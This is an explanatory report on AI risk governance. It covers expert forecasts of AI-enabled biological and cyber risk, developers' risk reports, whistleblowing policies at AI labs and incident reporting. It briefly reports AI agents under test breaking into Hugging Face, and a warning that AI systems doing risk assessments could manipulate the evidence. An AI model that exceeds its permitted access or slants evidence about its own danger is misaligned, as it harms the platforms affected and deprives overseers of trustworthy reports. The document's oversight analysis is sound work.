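In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if AI models gained certain abilities or if companies and governments took certain precautions.

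The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test consists of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, written with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

In another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So the experts thought that two fairly ordinary precautions could remove most of the added risk.

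One of the forecasts proved wrong almost at once. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. On the experts' own reasoning, that put the risk nearer to 1.5 per cent than to 0.3 per cent.

After August 2025, the institute asked another panel, of 77 people, about a slightly broader event, an outbreak that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median forecast was again 0.3 per cent, even though AI had already passed the virology test. The panels had different members and slightly different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people may overstate in advance how much a test result would alarm them.

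Participants in that second survey also predicted the results of a real experiment. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The non-profit Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to learn three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Beforehand, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

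| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no measurable difference in the trial, though every group had expected it to help. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Parry and colleagues warn against reading too much into the ranking, because the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. The trial's percentages also rest on small numbers, about four successes with AI and five without, which are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

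It is useful because forecasters had said beforehand how a given result would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent. When they learned the actual result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

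In one study, experts expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a written test of laboratory knowledge, while in the other they assumed too readily that AI would help a beginner do laboratory work. A company therefore could not correct such forecasts by making them all more pessimistic. It would need to record forecast accuracy separately for each kind of question.

### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

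Cyberattacks are common, so there is more to measure than with biological attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's approach to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the yearly damage by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attempt.

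In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000, so the yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 50%, the damage rises about fivefold, to roughly $101 million. Moderate errors in the four estimates multiply in the same way.

The team first used threat intelligence and past cases to set a baseline for attacks with little or no AI. It then asked how each number in the baseline would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve particular problems from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For the scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The team asked each expert for up to fifty estimates, with ranges and reasons.

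That was too slow to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges and combined them into a distribution of possible damages.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage, and an AI that could solve every benchmark problem raised it further. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, while in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

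In the other two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell, partly because the simulated experts thought clumsy AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which left out the rare, very costly attacks that raise an average. At least some of the apparent fall therefore came from the method.

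Human and simulated experts gave different estimates for the scenario that both groups assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened these gaps, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The human experts also disagreed with each other, and one gave a figure three times lower than the baseline that AI was expected to raise.

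Nobody yet knows which group was closer. Jackson and colleagues explain that backtesting, which compares a model's output with past events, is difficult even for cyberattacks. Sources disagree widely about the damage that attacks cause, and public lists of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, there will also be fewer attacks without it for comparison. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

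### What developers publish

Among the leading developers, Anthropic's documents come closest to containing forecasts. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models. One of the policy's thresholds also requires a forecast, because Anthropic must judge whether it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible cause. The policy defines doubling as two years' progress in one year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain, a figure that someone could predict in advance and check.

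The risk levels are harder to check because Anthropic gives them in words. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its estimate for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Forecasters should revise their estimates after incidents, but "low" could mean one chance in twenty or one in ten thousand, so no later event could show that Anthropic had been wrong.

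A staff survey behind the February report had a similar flaw. Anthropic's models had already mastered most of its tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49 per cent. If the model then failed to replace anybody, the first should get a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second 0.24.

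Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for "less than 1 per cent" or a free choice of percentage. The last change would turn the survey into forecasts that Anthropic could score three months later.

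Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for the company's safety work, reports whether the company has met them, and keeps an archive of old ones. In April 2026 the company marked two goals as complete: starting a set of ambitious research projects, and writing an internal report on data retention. This is a form of accountability, but the company chooses its own goals and largely controls whether it meets them, so the record is little evidence of how well it predicts dangers.

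OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI rely on thresholds in the framework versions that METR compared in December 2025. OpenAI's "High" level covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capability a model would need to follow one. Its threshold for weapons of mass destruction refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which implies a probability without stating one. xAI puts more weight on numerical benchmarks than most companies, although its framework describes them as measures it "may utilize". Forecasting is not among the nine elements that METR lists as common to such frameworks.

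None of the four companies appears to have published scores for its own forecasts of capability or risk. Individuals sometimes make predictions that others could score. In May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance of fully autonomous AI research and development before 2029 at more than 60 per cent, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). The prediction has a date and a probability, but to score it people would still have to agree on what counts as fully autonomous.

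### Objections to putting numbers on AI risk

A figure in dollars or deaths can look far more certain than the guesses behind it. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether the data could support very detailed models, which may give a false sense of accuracy. Some of a model's parameters usually rise and fall together. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so multiplying the separate probabilities understates the chance that an attack succeeds. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be linked in this way, and one with ten parameters has 45, but most models leave out all such links. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by asking how likely each step is if the one before it has succeeded.

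Their main reply is that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, whereas two people can both accept "moderate risk" and mean different things. Forecasters can also give a range. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the likelihood of each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years, so that an average would not hide a small chance of disaster. Jackson and colleagues add that several rough models can be more useful than one elaborate model. One model might estimate yearly damage at $50 million and another at $500 million, yet the same safeguard could reduce the damage most in both.

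This is a good defence of using numbers to choose between safeguards, but a weaker one of using them to show that a risk is small enough to accept. Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk. An estimate above a company's limit is then a reason to stop, but one below it does not prove that the model is safe. The European code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus yet on what that is.

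Another objection is that experts have a poor record of predicting the speed of AI progress, as the virology forecast showed. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Conditional forecasts avoid some of this difficulty because they estimate the risk if AI gains a given capability, whenever that happens. The poor record is also a reason to keep scoring forecasts, since the virology error is known only because the institute wrote the forecast down.

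*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. This precedent only partly supports using expert judgement for AI, because AI developers have no comparable failure data to start from.

Concerns about commercial pressure are harder to answer. A developer benefits from low estimates of risk, and perhaps also from high forecasts of capability that attract investors, so its forecasts could be wrong in both directions. The staff survey shows how bias might arise without anyone lying. Employees could see from its title and opening line that it would help decide whether stricter safety requirements applied, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the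 follow-ups, but it had only summaries of them. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review, although it removed nothing.

Anthropic's decision to raise its own risk level in August is some evidence against the most cynical view. But having outsiders forecast the same questions, and publishing both sets of scores, is better protection. A company would then struggle to explain why it consistently predicted fewer control failures than it had.

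### AI systems as forecasters

Scoring many forecasts takes many forecasters, and SaferAI's study shows how scarce experts are. AI systems may soon make up for much of the shortage. Murray and colleagues point out that these systems only need to match human forecasters to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper. Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, compares AI bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. The professionals won its comparisons in 2024 and early 2025, but the bots have since come much closer.

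A developer could have AI systems forecast hundreds of precursors every month at little cost, including test scores, near misses and control failures, then score the forecasts and keep the systems that do best.

The results are much weaker evidence of how well bots forecast catastrophes. Tournament questions are answered within weeks or months, so developers can find out which bots are good and improve the rest. Questions about AI-enabled epidemics have produced no such answers. Tournaments also put little weight on telling very small probabilities apart, the skill that matters most for forecasting catastrophes. A bot that gives 1 per cent when it should give 0.1 per cent loses almost no points on an ordinary question, but in a risk register the same error makes an epidemic look ten times as likely as it is.

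SaferAI's study provides some direct evidence that simulated experts are weak at forecasting extreme outcomes. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts allowed for a wider range of very bad results, but the experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. That model is more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

A developer that asks its own model how dangerous its models are also risks getting a slanted answer. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being able to manipulate the evidence. A model with a good record of forecasting elections and share prices could still do this. Comparing its forecasts with those of other companies' models and human forecasters would make a slanted answer easier to spot.

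## OpenAI's exit agreements and the whistleblowing policies that followed

Employees are often the only people who know that a control is off, or that somebody adjusted a forecast to suit a launch date. Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI and criticised it in public risked losing the equity they had earned there.

### A lifelong promise not to criticise

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over several years. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, OpenAI could cancel equity that had already vested. In two cases Vox reviewed, employees had seven days to sign before the documents expired.

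OpenAI also had leverage over former staff because its documents let it exclude people from share sales. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could generally sell only when the company arranged a sale. A former employee who criticized the company might have kept their equity but never been able to sell it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who worked on forecasting, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, by his estimate at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The threat of losing vested equity was greatest for people like him, who had stayed long enough to earn a lot of it and to learn a lot about the company.

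On 18 May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their promise not to disparage the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

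OpenAI still had that exception in 2025, when it answered in a Future of Life Institute survey that it had no non-disparagement clauses apart from mutual ones in specific cases. Anthropic publicly gave up such clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

OpenAI may well never have cancelled anybody's equity, but the clause could silence people without being enforced. Former employees could not find out how the company had treated others who left, because those people had promised not to talk about it.

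### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo signed it, and six others signed anonymously. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported that they accused AI companies of retaliating against people who spoke out about safety. The letter's main argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

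They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested benefits because of such criticism.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- It will support open criticism, and let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
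- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would judge when the other routes had failed. The signatories limited it somewhat by agreeing that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try that first.

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, to impede anyone from contacting it about possible violations. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators,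 according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

The letter asked for promises, whereas the complaint relied on a rule that already applied to OpenAI. But that rule protects reports about breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors. If a company builds a dangerous model without misleading anyone about it, an employee who reports the danger needs some other protection.

### How a working channel would handle a report

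The engineer at the invented company has found that a manager switched off the account monitor for the largest customers. In a well-designed system, the engineer can report this in writing, by phone or in person to someone other than the manager. Contractors and former employees can use the same channel, which covers breaches of the company's safety framework as well as the law. The recipient acknowledges the report within seven days, a deadline the Future of Life Institute uses when scoring companies' policies.

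If the engineer prefers to stay anonymous, they fill in a web form, often on a system run by an outside firm, and receive a case number. They can use it to log in again and answer the investigator's questions without giving a name. With a one-way form, the investigator couldn't ask for missing details, such as which customers were affected. The report's contents can still narrow down who wrote it, for example if only three people could have seen the monitor's settings, so the company also has to restrict who reads the report and forbid anyone to look for its author.

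The investigator should not answer to the manager or to anyone who gains from an early launch. Legal departments often run these channels, and the US National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to be wary of them because a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest, not that of the person reporting. The investigator also needs technical help, because a personnel officer could interview everyone involved and still be unable to tell from the logs whether the monitor was running.

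Within three months, the investigator tells the engineer what the investigation found and what the company has done about it. In this case, the company would switch the monitor back on, correct the risk register and find out why nobody had noticed. An engineer who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to someone who took no part in the investigation. Reports about the chief executive go directly to a committee of the board.

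The engineer can also go to a regulator at any time, without telling the company. Going to the press is more contentious. The institute's criteria call for protecting disclosures to the press when internal and official routes have failed, or when the danger to the public is imminent or obvious.

Retaliation may come months later, as a poor review, a move to another project or a smaller equity grant, so the criteria require the company to watch for it for at least a year after the investigation closes. If it happens, the company should restore the job or the equity, or pay compensation. In the institute's 2025 survey, none of the four companies that answered this question (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) indicated that its policy set out such remedies. Three of them had defined punishments for people who retaliate, which may deter future retaliation but don't compensate the employee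 who was harmed.

### OpenAI's policy of 2024 and Anthropic's of 2025

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, before the exit agreements became public, according to OpenAI (2026). In October 2024 it published the three-page policy behind the line, becoming the first frontier developer to publish such a policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project founded in 2024 that supports insiders at AI companies, describes the contents of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

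| | OpenAI, October 2024 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Any breach of law or company policy, including policies on AI safety | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies deal with everything else |
| People covered | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Recipient | A manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
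| Anonymity | Through the Integrity Line; staff may not try to identify the reporter | Through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool |
| Checks on the system itself | None mentioned | Ongoing monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

OpenAI's policy was broader, but it was weak on the kind of concern that the Right to Warn signatories had raised. The company investigated alleged misconduct, but it referred objections about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. If an employee thought a launch was unsafe but could not point to a broken rule, the complaint might have gone to the people who had planned the launch. The company decided whether to give feedback, and only people who gave their names could expect any.

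Anthropic's policy covers less, but it makes breaches of the company's safety framework reportable even when they are legal. This protection narrows if the company removes commitments from the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, so an employee who now thinks the company should pause has no breach of that commitment to report.

Independence is also a problem, because the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the framework and many reports of a breach would be about that officer's own area of work. When Anthropic published the policy, the officer was Jared Kaplan and the president was Daniela Amodei, both co-founders. Amodei also sat on the board, so sending complaints about Kaplan to her arguably kept an earlier promise of a route to the board, but the complaints still stayed within the group of people who run the company.

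### OpenAI's revision of January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. The Compliance team now coordinates the handling of reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. The policy also states that staff may go to a government authority without notifying the company.

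AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI its findings, but OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. AIWI made thirteen recommendations and, by its preliminary count, the new version at least partly addresses eight of them. The policy still has no appeals process, and OpenAI does not explain how independent the Compliance team is.

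AIWI counts the new deadlines among the main improvements, but OpenAI sets them only for reports of misconduct. "AI Safety Concerns" follow a separate procedure, in which Compliance consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. It aims to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and the policy sets no deadline for completing it.

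The engineer's report could fit either procedure. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. Whoever sorts the reports would decide whether this report gets an investigator and a deadline.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for treating disagreements about safety differently from accusations of misconduct. People can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough, and an investigator cannot settle that question as they might an accusation of fraud. But an investigator can establish the facts behind the disagreement, such as whether the monitor was off and whether the people who approved the launch knew. It is unclear whether the experts who would look into this come from inside or outside OpenAI.

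The 2026 policy is also weaker in one respect. The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters, but the main text of the 2026 policy has no such rule. It instead assures staff that the company cannot access metadata that would reveal a reporter's identity, which does little to protect a reporter whose colleagues can guess who they are.

### Promises that an employee may not be able to enforce

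Most American technology workers have "at-will" contracts, under which the company can dismiss them for almost any reason. AIWI points out that a promise in an internal policy creates a legal right only if the company says it does and does not take it back in the contract. Federal law also leaves gaps. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not protect people who report inside their company but not to the SEC.

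AIWI cites two figures to show why this matters. In 2021, 75 per cent of the people who won SEC whistleblower awards had first raised the problem internally. In 95 per cent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, the victim had also reported internally first. If most whistleblowers report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, even if it does not increase their risk. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest, since (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) is roughly 6.3. The populations differ, so this is only a rough indication, but a higher rate is plausible because a company cannot retaliate against a report it does not know about.

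AIWI therefore advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious through an internal channel. This advice is sensible for the individual, but if everyone follows it, some companies will learn about their problems later than they could have.

### What the other developers disclose

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, according to the Future of Life Institute. When the institute asked in 2025, the company pointed to Google's public code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and mentioned several internal policies. It also said it would acknowledge reports within a week, give updates within 30 days and provide an outcome within 90, the most generous timetable of any respondent. Whistleblowers could go to regulators if it missed those deadlines.

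Meta has a public reporting line, and its code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute could not find that document.

xAI told the institute that it had a policy and kept it private. By its own account, the policy covered violations of laws and regulations. The other options in the survey, such as breaches of the company's safety framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns, were not among its answers. xAI has also stated, according to the Future of Life Institute, that it protects staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. An employee worried about a legal but dangerous decision could therefore go to the government if the threat was imminent, but the survey answers show no clear protection for raising it inside the company.

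Of the three Chinese developers the institute covered, Alibaba disclosed the most. Its code of ethics directs staff to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation, but the detailed rules are not public. The institute found nothing from DeepSeek, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, skipped the whistleblowing questions.

These documents reveal little about how a company treats its critics. Meta is the clearest example. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a memoir about working there, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. Her book is not about AI safety, but the case is relevant to any Meta researcher with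 a safety concern.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It used public documents and the companies' answers to its survey. The criteria fall into five areas: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety.

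| Company | Channels | Protection | Investigations | Governance | AI safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

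The order of the top three isn't meaningful because it depends on how the criteria are weighted. The overall score is the average of the scores for five areas, each of which contains four to eight criteria. If every criterion counted equally, OpenAI would come first with 5.2, followed by Google DeepMind with 5.1 and Anthropic with 5.0.

The differences between the columns are more informative. The leading companies had built ways to send a report in, but had published very little about what happened to it afterwards. All eight companies scored zero on eight criteria:

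- acknowledging a report within seven days
- a right to appeal
- watching for retaliation for a year
- protecting the people who handle reports
- measuring how well the system works
- rules on how long to keep records
- regular training
- certification by an outside auditor

Some individual scores are hard to explain. OpenAI received 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosure to the media as a last resort, although its policy at the time mentioned only government agencies. Google DeepMind received 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, despite its survey answer. The assessors seem to have accepted some unpublished claims and not others. The scores are reliable enough to distinguish Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from Meta and xAI, but not to distinguish the three leaders from each other.

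They also predate both Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revision. The institute's July 2026 index repeated the assessment and added Mistral. In the part on AI safety, Meta rose from 0 to 8, while Anthropic scored 10, Google DeepMind 9 and OpenAI 6. The index also grades governance and accountability overall, including the companies' legal structure and their record with whistleblowers. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−, and the other four failed. The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said the company had undermined them by enforcing the non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

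A company's record is the only whistleblowing indicator in the index that it cannot improve by redrafting a document. The record covers dismissals, leaks, resignations over safety and the use of non-disparagement agreements, and recent events count double. OpenAI's entry already includes one of the 2026 dismissals.

### Public policies and public outcomes

AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency about whistleblowing policies. At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report what, how it investigates and which protections apply. At Level 2, it publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

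When AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025, all six companies it rated (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) met Level 0, and only OpenAI met Level 1. Anthropic's publication that December brought it partway to Level 1, and none of the six has reached Level 2.

AIWI stresses that the test measures openness rather than quality. A company could therefore publish a terrible policy and pass Level 1. AIWI also applies the test loosely. Its description of Level 1 includes a clear statement that the policy gives staff enforceable rights, but OpenAI passed without one.

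The two sets of ratings are not fully independent either. The Future of Life Institute signed AIWI's call for publication, and AIWI uses the institute's survey data in its reviews. Kokotajlo also signed the call.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. xAI said its policy applies only to its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). But without seeing the policy, job candidates can't compare its protections with those of other companies, and regulators can't judge whether staff would report a serious danger. Even employees may find it awkward to ask about the procedures. One told AIWI that doing so "feels uncomfortable", and a former insider claimed that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on them.

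A more serious worry is that staff will treat whistleblowing as permission to release trade secrets. Transformer considers this a legitimate fear for executives, but it is a reason to write the policy carefully rather than hide it. OpenAI publishes its policy and still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, citing national security, except where the law protects the disclosure. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) adds that these documents describe procedures and legal guarantees, which don't help competitors. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, publishes its policy, as do Heineken and the bank ABN Amro.

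Companies could also argue, correctly, that a published text proves little about how they treat people, but that is a reason to publish more than the text. Preparing internal documents for release does take time, as companies could also point out, but companies of this size can easily spare it.

Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

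### What outcome data would add

Two developers of the same size with identical policies could receive very different numbers of reports. If one receives none in a year, it may have had nothing to report, or its staff may not trust the channel. An anonymous survey could help to show which explanation is right. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70 per cent of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

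The first company may look worse but be healthier. A 2020 George Washington University study, cited by AIWI, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both encouraging reports and obeying the law. The finding is still a good reason not to treat a low number of reports as a success.

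Suppose 24 of the first company's 30 reports were anonymous, and three of the six people who gave their names left within a year, when the usual rate was one in ten. The anonymous reports would suggest that most people who used the channel did not trust the company with their names. If the six named reporters were as likely to leave as other employees, three or more would leave in about one year in sixty. Even if the company had never dismissed anyone for speaking up and had not changed its policy, an employee who saw those figures would hesitate to sign a report.

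Departures matter because insiders mostly expect retaliation that leaves no record. One told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A company can find such consequences by comparing the pay, promotions and departures of people who have reported concerns with those of similar colleagues who have not.

Other figures would show how well the channel works. The time from report to first reply would show whether OpenAI responds within its stated two business days. The share of safety concerns that led to a change, such as a delayed launch or a repaired control, would show whether its separate procedure for those concerns has any effect. The number of appeals and their outcomes would show whether staff appeal often but never win.

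The main difficulty with publishing whistleblowing statistics is that small numbers can identify people. If a company reports one complaint about biological safeguards in the second quarter, everyone on that team may know who made it. A developer could publish totals for several years together, or give the details to an external evaluator who publishes only conclusions. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, slightly more than half published statistics on whistleblowing cases, most of them in their annual reports.

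Anthropic has come closest among AI developers. It has committed to measuring compliance with its reporting policy, and AIWI notes that Anthropic informally gave METR some information on how much its staff used the channel.

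## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Employees usually turn to a board or a regulator after incident reporting, the ordinary route for raising problems, has failed. The best-documented AI example so far is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction.

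### From detection to correction

In the invented company's near miss, a user obtained most of the steps for growing a pathogen before staff closed the account. A full response has six steps:

1. Detection: a monitor, an employee or an outsider notices the problem. The report records when it began as well as when somebody noticed, which in this case was nine days later.
2. Severity grading: staff on call decide how serious the event is, and the grade determines who hears about it and how soon.
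3. Notice to those affected: the company tells anyone the event harmed or exposed, so that they can protect themselves.
4. Notice to the authorities: the company informs the police or a regulator if the law requires it or the danger extends beyond the company.
5. Root-cause analysis: investigators look for the reason behind the immediate fault. The monitor was slow, perhaps because nobody had ever tested it against a patient user.
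6. Corrective action: each fix gets an owner, a deadline and a test, and the report stays open until the fix passes.

Many near misses go no further than the second step, when staff grade the event. A near miss always gets the lowest grade if staff consider only the harm it did. Grading by the harm it could plausibly have done would send this near miss straight to the head of safeguards.

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Suppose that for every user who obtains a full set of instructions, 30 others nearly do. Investigating those near misses gives a company 30 chances to find the weakness before a user succeeds, rather than only one chance afterwards.

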